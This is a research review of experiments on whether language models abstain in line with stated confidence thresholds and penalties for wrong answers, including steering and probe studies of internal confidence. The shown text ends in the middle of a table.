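The share of questions a model declines doesn't show whether its decisions about individual questions are consistent. A model that declines 20% of the questions at thresholds of both 75% and 90% might decline the same ones each time or a completely different set. Moon therefore applied the consistency check described earlier at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%, looking for questions that a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one.

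Suppose a model declines to name a film's director when the threshold for answering is 75%, then names someone when it is 90%. If the model is following the rule, the first decision means it gives its answer at most a 75% chance of being correct, and the second means it gives it at least a 90% chance. Both can't be true unless its confidence changed between the two decisions. Checking for this kind of inconsistency doesn't require a stated confidence or a correct answer to compare with, so poor calibration and grading errors can't cause a model to fail.

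Without the abstention line, the 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, ranging from 1.4% for the most consistent version to 40.1% for the least. The average is larger than the 5.5-point fall in total abstention because reversals in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total.

Such reversals could have two causes other than disregard for the rule. Reading "90%" might change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and Moon's design can't exclude that. The choice between answering and declining might also be so close that any small edit to the prompt changes it. Random sampling can't explain the reversals, because Moon always took the most likely next token.

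With the abstention line, the models were much more consistent, giving inconsistent responses on only 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions. Most of them declined almost every question at every threshold. This would be the right policy for a model that gave nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. OLMo 3's final version, for example, declined 483 of the 500 questions at every threshold, and got 32% of those right when made to answer them.

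The models could have been more selective, however. Moon recalibrated their P(True) scores, the probabilities they assign to their own answers being correct, and applied the threshold to those. With this method, the models would have declined 54% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and 96% at 90%. That is an increase of about 42 percentage points, whereas the models' actual abstention did not increase.

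A good score also doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. The larger OLMo 2 32B scored +0.33 at 75% without the abstention line, well above the 0 for always abstaining. But it declined 40% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%. A model that declines the same hard questions at every threshold can earn points at one of them without responding to the number in the prompt.

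### Why the results differ

The prompts in Kalai and colleagues' study stated the threshold, whereas those in RiskEval and in Mohamadi and colleagues' study gave a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. That could explain some of the difference in their results. Whether the prompt uses rewards or penalties probably matters less for frontier models, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small test with error penalties. Their suggested wording for penalties also states the threshold.

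Stating a threshold isn't enough, though. Moon used the same rule with small open models, and also tested four of them on a checked version of SimpleQA. Unlike the frontier models, none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. More capable models may be better at following such a rule, but Mohamadi and colleagues also used frontier models, and those hardly responded to penalties.

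The type of question is another likely reason. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and most of the models Kalai and colleagues tested got about as many wrong as right. Claude Opus 4.5 already declined a third of the questions without being told to. Mohamadi and colleagues mainly used GSM8K, which is easy for most current models, so there are few wrong answers to withhold and little benefit in looking for them when penalties are low.

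Researchers also count abstentions differently. RiskEval looks for the word ABSTAIN and Wu and colleagues look for the letter N, while Kalai and colleagues have a language model judge whether a reply attempts the question. Moon compared judging replies by content with the stricter method of counting only explicit declarations, both under the plain scoring rule. Judged by content, about 20% of replies were abstentions, but more than a third of those did not declare it in their first sentence. For one model trained by reinforcement learning, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the stricter method counted 1%. Under the stricter method, the inconsistent decisions were also concentrated in OLMo 3, where they affected 32% to 54% of questions, compared with no more than 2.3% for the other models.

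## Where does the stated number come from, and does it guide the decision to answer?

Three 2026 papers from Google DeepMind investigate where inside the model the stated number comes from. In the models they examined, confidence forms as the model finishes its answer, before any request for a number, and a closely related internal state influences whether the model stands by the answer. None of the papers uses prompts that state a penalty for errors, so any conclusions about penalties are inferences from their results.

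### When confidence forms

Kumaran and colleagues used the prompt described at the start, which shows a model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks for one of ten confidence classes. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on trivia questions. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request, by going back over the question and answer, or it might do so while processing the answer and retrieve the result when asked.

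The order of the prompt makes it possible to test whether the model forms its confidence before it is asked to state it. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The request for confidence comes after the answer, so activations at the line break directly after the answer can't reflect the request. If they already carry the model's confidence, it must have formed before the request.

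Kumaran and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations as the model runs. Their pattern was the average activation for high-confidence questions minus the average for low-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the last colon of the prompt, where the model is about to write its confidence, but the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break.

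The line break might encode the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues transplanted the activations there from one question to another. When a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Transplanting in the opposite direction raised it. Transplants between questions with similar confidence caused only the general disruption expected from inserting foreign activations.

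Another experiment removed the answer's influence by replacing the activations of its tokens with averages from other questions. Stated confidence then dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly reversed the drop.

Kumaran and colleagues also cut the links that carry information from one token to another. Cutting the links from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than cutting an irrelevant link did. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of replies. The same cut had no clear effect with the long ten-class prompt, perhaps because the information also reached the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

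These effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route to the stated number but not necessarily the only one. They saw the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and general-knowledge questions, and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small. In Magistral, disabling the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the same information.

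### More than a readout of token probabilities

In Gemma, the stated number appears to be more than log-probability confidence put into words. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for its first answer token, didn't change stated confidence.

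In a much larger sample of 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two kinds of confidence, averaging 0.135 on individual questions. The correlation is weak partly because models use only a few points on the scale. If a model gives nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, the number can't reflect small differences in probability, whatever its source.

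Information beyond token probabilities doesn't necessarily make the stated number more accurate. On Gemma's trivia answers, average token log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The line break seems to hold information that affects the stated number without making it a better guide to correctness.

### A threshold that no prompt states

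In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to a four-option multiple-choice format and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In the baseline phase, the models had to choose one of four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In a separate run, they asked the models to state their confidence. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

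Abstention was more common on questions where baseline confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues described the relationship with a smooth curve,

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bC)),

where C is baseline log-probability confidence and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's choices. Abstaining and answering are equally likely when a − bC is zero, so the implicit threshold is C = a/b. For Gemma, on a question of average difficulty, a is about 2.14 and b is 5.57, which gives a threshold of 38%. The curve is gradual. Gemma would abstain about 74% of the time at 20% confidence and still about 23% of the time at 60%.

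| Model | Questions declined | Implicit threshold | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

The last column applies the earlier formula, t/(1 − t), to each threshold. When given no scoring rule, Gemma behaved roughly as if a wrong answer lost 0.6 points, and DeepSeek as if it lost nearly 3 points.

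GPT-4o's figure is uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues report 77%, but their coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone, 2.746 and 4.871, give 56%. Their fuller regression, which also includes question difficulty and other features, gives a figure close to 77%.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant information. But it left much unexplained, since confidence alone scored about 0.11 on a scale of fit where 1 means perfect prediction. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their results therefore describe models that readily abstain when offered the option, unlike most of those in RiskEval.

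Stated confidence improved the prediction of whether a model would answer in all four models, even after accounting for log-probability confidence. For GPT-4o, adding it to a regression on the other features raised the fit from 0.153 to 0.215. Stated confidence came from a separate run and wasn't available to the models when they chose whether to answer, so the number can't have guided the choice, and both must depend on something else inside the model.

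### Changing confidence from inside

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma while it had the option to abstain. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the two groups wouldn't reflect accuracy. They then added the difference between the groups' average activations to Gemma's activations as it processed 500 other questions.

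Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%. Steering therefore changed how often Gemma answered much more than it improved the selection of which answers to withhold.

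Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because they measured the change in confidence as a shift of probability from the abstain option to the best answer. Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so that shift is almost the same thing as the decision. The steering pattern also came from comparing questions by the gap between answering and abstaining, and that gap mixes confidence in an answer with a general readiness to give one.

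The steering was applied to the last token before Gemma's choice, but in the trivia experiments, steering at that position had no effect on stated confidence. The difference may be due to the multiple-choice format, since the model has already read every possible answer by that point. Even so, the result doesn't establish that the same state drives both abstention and the stated number.

### Following an instructed threshold

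In the last phase, the prompt set a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. It instructed the model to choose an answer and rate its probability of being correct without writing the rating down. If its confidence was above T, the model was to give the answer. Otherwise, it was to write "5", a request to consult an all-knowing model.

Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. In GPT-4o, the threshold and baseline confidence affected abstention about equally. For one of its harder questions, at 80% confidence, the fitted curve predicts that GPT-4o abstains about 24% of the time when the threshold is 10% and 80% of the time when it is 90%. That is a substantial change, but a model following the rule would never abstain at the lower threshold and always abstain at the higher one.

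GPT-4o was also too cautious at low thresholds. When told to answer if more than 10% confident, it needed about 60% confidence before it was as likely to answer as to abstain. On a question with four options, even a random guess clears a 10% threshold. A threshold of 100% should rule out every answer, but the curve predicts that GPT-4o would still answer about 30% of the time when it was 95% confident.

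The next table gives the instructed threshold at which each model would be equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is 80%. For a model that followed the rule, this threshold would be 80%. The published figures are for the hardest question difficulty, and the last column uses the published coefficients to adjust them to average difficulty.

| Model | Effect of one point of confidence, in threshold points | Even chance, hardest questions | Even chance, average questions |
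|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 62% |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as close to the ideal, but after the adjustment this holds only for the hardest questions. On questions of average difficulty, when told to answer only if at least 96% confident, it would still answer about half the time at 80% confidence. The researchers suggest that such departures arise because the models implicitly weigh errors and needless abstentions differently, or because their confidence is inaccurate. The offer of help from an all-knowing model may also have made the models more likely to abstain than if they could only say "I don't know".

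The prompt's wording affected Gemma's answers, as it did for the models in the previous section. With the prompt used for the other three models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's row therefore shows how it performs with a favourable prompt.

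### Did the threshold change confidence too?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that an instructed threshold mainly changes the decision to answer and leaves the model's underlying confidence unchanged, because baseline confidence still predicted abstention at every threshold. But they recorded baseline confidence before the models saw any threshold, so the threshold could not have affected it. They acknowledge that the instruction might also affect confidence itself.

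In GPT-4o, log-probability confidence measured with the threshold in the prompt had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the threshold's own correlation with abstention was only 0.11. With baseline confidence, the two correlations were similar in size, at −0.69 and 0.63. Confidence measured after the instruction apparently already reflected the threshold's effect.

Some of this is arithmetic, because the probabilities of the four answers and the abstain option add up to 1. An instruction that makes abstaining more probable leaves less probability for the answers, so log-probability confidence can fall even if the best answer is just as likely to be correct. Researchers who want a confidence measure that doesn't depend on the threshold need to measure it without offering the abstain option, or rescale the answers' probabilities to add up to 1 without it.

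The experiment shows that GPT-4o can respond to an instructed threshold. But it did not measure the model's stated confidence while a threshold was in the prompt, so we can't tell whether that confidence would have stayed the same.

### Correctness or commitment

If stated confidence and the choice to answer share a source, the number might be a better guide to what the model will do than to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models, four of which write out their reasoning. Each model answered a question and, in a separate step, stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit by showing it to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know".

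Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the first-stage confidence predicted each outcome. For the decision to answer, AUROC is the probability that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds.

Stated confidence predicted the decision to answer better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision, over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For log-probability confidence, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The gap for stated confidence remained when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the prompt that offered the choice.

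A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. The perfectly calibrated model from the first section gave 80% to five answers and 40% to the other five, and had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness. If it commits to every 80% answer and withholds every 40% one, its AUROC for the decision is 1. The gap is 0.29, even though the model only compares its estimate with a threshold.

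### What remains after removing token probabilities

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence could predict. In the models without written reasoning, log-probability confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so Kumaran used it as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. The remainder for each question is the stated confidence minus the value predicted from log-probability confidence. For example, if the predicted value is 70% but the model states 85%, the remainder is +15 points.

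Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only an imperfect report of that evidence, the part of it that log-probability confidence couldn't predict would be noise, and would predict neither correctness nor the decision to answer. But that part predicted the later decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. The part of log-probability confidence that stated confidence couldn't predict had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

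Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. But stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers to some extent, and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

The remainder could also come from errors in the model's internal estimate of correctness, if the model both reports that estimate and acts on it. When the estimate is 15 points too high, for example, the model states too much confidence and is also too willing to answer. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was estimating correctness. Noise would predict neither the decision nor correctness only if it affected the report but not the decision.

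In several combinations, wrong answers were slightly more common when the remainder was higher. This counts against the remainder containing extra evidence about correctness, but the report and the decision could still rely on the same faulty estimate.

The analysis is also weaker for reasoning models. Their reasoning has often made the final answer nearly certain as the next token by the time they write it, so the answer token's probability reflects little of any earlier uncertainty. Kumaran had log-probability confidence for only seven of the 16 combinations involving reasoning models, and in four of those seven, stated confidence was the better guide to correctness. Subtracting the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities predict therefore can't remove most of the evidence about the answer. The gap also appeared in reasoning models, with a median of 0.16, but the evidence for its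 explanation comes largely from the four non-reasoning models.

### The state after the answer

Kumaran then tested whether Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer predicted its later decision to commit or abstain. At that point, the model had not yet seen any prompt about abstaining. A probe, here a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Stated confidence (as a class and as a number) and log-probability confidence together predicted the decision with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the activations did, so even combined, these measures don't capture the whole internal state.

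The pattern that predicted whether Gemma would answer or abstain was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted whether its answer was correct. The decision pattern also split the questions into two groups instead of spreading them evenly. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model had settled on an answer.

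A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Kumaran also steered the model. He built one pattern from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low log-probability confidence, then removed from the first whatever it shared with the second. Using the remaining pattern to steer Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering with the log-probability pattern, after removing the shared part, also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence isn't the only signal that affects the decision.

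The probes gave similar results on Gemma 3 27B, but that model's two patterns were too alike to separate, so Kumaran didn't repeat the steering test on it. The claim that something specific to stated confidence influences the decision therefore depends on one model and 200 test questions.

### Confidence can matter while penalties don't

These findings are compatible with RiskEval, where neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose. A model can use its confidence to decide which questions to answer and still barely change its threshold when the penalty rises. For example, a model that answers only when its confidence is above 40% will withhold its least certain answers at both λ = 1 and λ = 100.

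GPT-5-nano's results in RiskEval are consistent with a fixed, fairly low confidence threshold for answering. At high penalties, the model seems to have declined about a fifth of the questions on HLE but almost none on GPQA, where it was more confident. However, Wang and colleagues didn't fit such a threshold to the data, and the two question sets differ in many other ways.

GPT-4o's response to instructed confidence thresholds shows that a prompt can change when a model abstains. But that prompt gave the required confidence and included an instruction to compare the model's own confidence with it, whereas RiskEval's prompt gave only the points.

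### Testing the commitment account

Varying the penalty for wrong answers could help show which of the two explanations of Kumaran's results is right. A larger penalty is a reason to be less willing to answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. If stated confidence measures willingness to answer, it should therefore fall whenever a penalty lowers that willingness, but if it is an estimate of correctness, even a faulty one, it should stay the same.

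| What stated confidence measures | Penalty leaves willingness to answer unchanged | Penalty lowers willingness to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | Stays flat | Stays flat |
| Readiness to commit | Stays flat | Falls |

RiskEval's models mostly fall in the middle column, where both accounts predict flat confidence. Their results can't count for or against the commitment account, because the penalty didn't make them answer less often. A useful test needs a model that clearly abstains more as the penalty rises, and a record of its stated confidence in the same answers at each penalty.

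Zong and colleagues came closer to such a test with GPT-5 mini. Their payoffs changed how often the model declined to answer, and it gave a best guess and a confidence figure even when it said "I don't know". Without the honesty principles, a reward of 0.4 for abstaining made it decline more often, and its calibration error rose slightly. Adding a penalty of 1 made it decline more often still, but calibration error fell. If the model was overconfident under all three prompts, a general fall in confidence should have reduced calibration error both times. But accuracy may have changed as well, so these results are inconclusive.

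If a model first writes "I don't know" and then reports low confidence to match, its responses would also appear to support the commitment account. Asking for confidence in a separate step, as Kumaran did, would reduce this problem, as long as the penalty stays in the prompt.

### Does the penalty reach the internal state?

RiskEval shows that changing the penalty has little effect on stated confidence or abstention in ten models. One possible explanation is that the text of the penalty doesn't change the internal state from which a model draws its stated number. This is an inference from separate experiments, since the evidence that changing the internal state can change both stated confidence and abstention comes from steering Gemma models, which were not among the ten.

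RiskEval's scoring rule comes before the model's answer, so the activations that follow the answer can draw on it. But the penalty might change those activations without affecting behaviour, just as the probes found information at positions where steering did nothing. It might also lower the model's readiness to commit, but by too little to move a coarse confidence figure from 95% to 90% or to push many answers below a low threshold.

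To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the penalty and record the activations after the answer in the same experiment. None of the three DeepMind papers does this, nor does any other study found so far. Kumaran's decision probe would suit such an experiment because it detects a tendency to abstain even on questions the model goes on to answer.

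## Why does the stated penalty have so little effect?

Models probably disregard a stated penalty mainly because their training rewarded answering regardless of the prompt, although few experiments test this directly. Two other possible explanations are that they can't calculate whether answering is worth the risk, and that they don't combine the steps unless a prompt separates them. Many models choose sensibly between gambles when a prompt gives them the probabilities and payoffs, so inability to calculate is a poor explanation for the stronger ones. They do much worse when they also have to answer a question and judge their own answer. The simplest training reward gives them no incentive to learn to combine these tasks.

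### Giving the model its probability

Moon tested whether small open models can apply a threshold when they only have to compare two numbers and don't have to estimate either. Each prompt gave a model a question, its own earlier answer, and the probability that the answer was correct, which ranged from 20% to 95%. The prompt then gave the usual rule, with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, and asked the model either to give the answer or to abstain.

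Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should change the decision from answering to abstaining when the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, and should make no difference at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon's responsiveness score takes the average fall in the probability of answering where the decision should change and subtracts the average fall where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule strictly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions of 3–8B models averaged 0.037.

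A model can score well below 1 just because it shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as its stated probability rises. OLMo 3's final version was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%. This midpoint should have risen by 40 percentage points, but it rose by only 13. The model scored 0.093, while a model with an equally gradual shift and correct midpoints would score about 0.22.

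Some models may also have relied only partly on the probability stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) estimates about as much weight as the stated figure. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only a quiz with a candidate answer, the scores of the three Tulu 3 versions rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Tulu 3 can therefore compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but it mostly fails to do so when the prompt contains a real question. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still scored only 0.14 to 0.17 in the quiz version, so it may be unable to apply the rule.

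Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though Moon tested them on only 20 questions. They could partly apply the rule when the prompt gave them a probability, but when they had to judge their own answers, a higher threshold barely changed how often they abstained.

### Choosing between lotteries

At λ = 10, giving an answer that has an 80% chance of being correct is like taking a lottery with an 80% chance of gaining 1 point and a 20% chance of losing 10, while abstaining always scores 0. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of lotteries with stated odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, and compared their choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the higher expected payoff.

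The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the ideal player's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. For 360 human participants, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from the ideal. The study used just three basic pairs of lotteries, so it doesn't show that reasoning models handle every gamble well.

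Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models Mohamadi and colleagues tested with penalties of up to 100. In those tests, models typically declined under 1% of questions. Gemini chooses so well between stated lotteries that an inability to weigh a gain against a loss is unlikely to explain why it kept answering.

OLMo 3 7B allows a closer comparison because it comes in an Instruct version, which Moon used in the main experiments, and a Think version trained to reason at length. Ge and colleagues found that the Think version chose between lotteries much more like the ideal player. But when Moon gave it 100 short factual questions, it abstained on 35% of them at a 75% threshold and 38% at a 90% threshold. Those figures include replies where the model ran out of space while still reasoning, which happened on 17% and 22% of the questions. Without those replies, it abstained on 18% at the lower threshold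 and 16% at the higher one. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the model's skill with lotteries carried over to deciding when to answer.

One difference is that a lottery prompt states the odds. Ge and colleagues also ran a version that instead listed past payoffs, such as 20 draws of which 15 paid $100, so the model had to infer the odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose nearly as well as when the odds were stated, but most of the open reasoning models did much worse. A model's chance of answering a question correctly should be even harder to infer, because the prompt contains no record of the model's past results.

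### One prompt or three

Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to refuse. They suspected that models can perform each step but fail to combine them. To test this, they removed the question and posed the decision as a pure gamble among four options, using 100 paraphrases of the prompt. When answering couldn't earn any points, the models refused 93% to 99% of the gambles, but only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions with the same payoffs.

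Having a question to answer must have changed the models' decision. They answered GPQA questions that couldn't earn them anything, and overconfidence doesn't explain that. Failing to understand the payoffs doesn't explain it either, because the models refused the gamble when it came without a question.

Wu and colleagues then put the question back and tried two ways of separating the steps. A "stepwise" prompt told the model to answer the question, estimate its confidence and work out the expected score, all in a single reply. "Prompt chaining" used three prompts, each passing its result to the next. The first of these didn't mention points. The table shows average scores when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. Refusing every question would score 0.

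| Prompt | MedQA, six models | MMLU, six models | GPQA, six models | GPQA, o3-mini | GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | −1.74 | −1.41 |
| Stepwise | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | −1.94 | −1.68 |
| Prompt chaining | −0.16 | +0.01 | −1.31 | −0.52 | −0.23 |

Listing the steps in one prompt hardly helped, which fits RiskEval's finding that telling models to use their confidence made little difference. Splitting them across three prompts helped a great deal, even for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Because Wu and colleagues gave the same models the same questions in each condition, their results are causal evidence that the form of the prompt affects the decision.

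Chaining also made the models calculate expected scores much more often. In one sample reply, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55 points and decided to answer. In another, a model with the same confidence skipped the calculation, argued that the possible loss outweighed the gain, and decided not to answer. A model that skips the calculation can be swayed by how large the penalty sounds.

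GPT-4o's results suggest that its chained decisions depended on the penalty. On GPQA, chaining raised its score from −3.21 to −0.05 when a wrong answer lost 8 points, but only from −1.41 to −1.12 when it lost 4. It must have refused nearly every question at the heavier penalty and answered most at the lighter one. That would happen if its stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 88.9%, the thresholds for answering at the lighter and heavier penalties. Its accuracy was far below 80%, so it still lost points at the lighter penalty despite applying the rule correctly to its inflated confidence.

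However, chaining also generally improved accuracy and calibration, so some of the gain came from better inputs to the decision rather than from the way the steps fit together. Chaining also lowered scores when the scoring rule favored guessing. With 8 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, the average GPQA score fell from 0.40 to 0.36 because the models still refused some questions.

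These experiments suggest that models fail to combine the steps, but they don't show why. A model might have trouble combining three tasks in one reply. Or it might have a strong habit of answering questions, which a separate prompt about a gamble doesn't trigger. Chaining would help under either explanation.

### A reward that never favours abstaining

Training could easily produce such a habit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct then has an average reward of p, and abstaining has a reward of 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

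Suppose a model abstains on a question with probability a, and otherwise gives an answer with probability p of being correct. Its average reward is

(1 − a) × p.

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, abstaining more often lowers a model's average reward on any question it has some chance of getting right. If that chance is 30%, a model that abstains 20% of the time averages 0.24, and one that never abstains averages 0.30. Training therefore pushes abstention towards zero on these questions. On a question the model can never get right, answering and abstaining earn the same reward, so training favours neither.

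The penalty λ doesn't appear in this calculation. If some training prompts announced a penalty of 10 while the actual reward remained 1 or 0, the best policy would ignore the announcement. A model whose threshold already depended on the penalty would give up a chance of reward whenever that threshold made it abstain. Training on this reward therefore wouldn't teach a model to use such a threshold, and might weaken one it already had.

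The proof covers one kind of reward, and developers also use others. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Training on that ranking could teach a model to abstain sometimes, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. But the ranking has no numbers, so it doesn't determine how much more often the model should abstain when the penalty rises from 1 to 100.

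### What benchmarks select for

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from training rewards to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. In their 2025 preprint, they examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer with errors.

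Developers consult accuracy scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods, so models can come to prefer guessing even if no single reward requires it. Kalai and colleagues tested a method in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a scoring rule in the prompt, the method raised Grok 4's score on SimpleQA from 0.02 to 0.21 when each error lost a point, but it cut accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

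This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much benchmark scores have influenced actual models. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring systems. Some benchmarks now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test on which GPT-5.5 usually guessed when it didn't know, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model on that test, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, so current models don't all guess whenever they are unsure.

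A benchmark with a fixed penalty still wouldn't teach a model to respond to a stated one. If a wrong answer always loses as much as a right one earns, the best policy on every prompt is to answer whenever confidence is above 50%. A model could follow that policy perfectly and still answer at 60% confidence when a prompt sets the penalty at 100.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

If rewards for correct answers suppress abstention, models with more of that training should abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that models should not answer definitively, for example because the answer is unknown, a premise is false or essential details are missing. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and worsened it even in maths and science, where reasoning models get the most training. Larger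 models were little better than smaller ones.

Reasoning models thus seem to be better at choosing between lotteries but worse at abstaining. If poor calculation were the main obstacle, models that calculate better should also abstain more appropriately, so the pattern fits the training explanation better. However, the two findings come from different studies, and most of Kirichenko and colleagues' questions have no answer. Recognising that a question is flawed is a different task from deciding whether 80% confidence is enough to answer, and their main comparison doesn't vary a stated penalty.

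*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This makes missing information a less likely reason that the stated penalty has so little effect.

The 24% figure is also only correlational evidence about the effect of rewards. A reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart can differ in training examples, reply length and much else besides the reward, and any of these differences might reduce abstention.

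### Before and after each training stage

Models with public training stages allow a finer comparison. All four model families in Moon's main set went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written replies, and then preference optimisation, which favours replies that judges prefer. The final versions also had reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, except for SmolLM3's, which is a merge of earlier versions.

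The table shows each model family at three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the final version. Responsiveness is the score from the test that supplied the probability. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with confidence read from the probabilities of the option letters.

| Family | Responsiveness | Abstention at a 75% threshold | Overconfidence |
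|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.037 → 0.085 → 0.093 | 48% → 70% → 70% | 0.18 → 0.26 → 0.27 |
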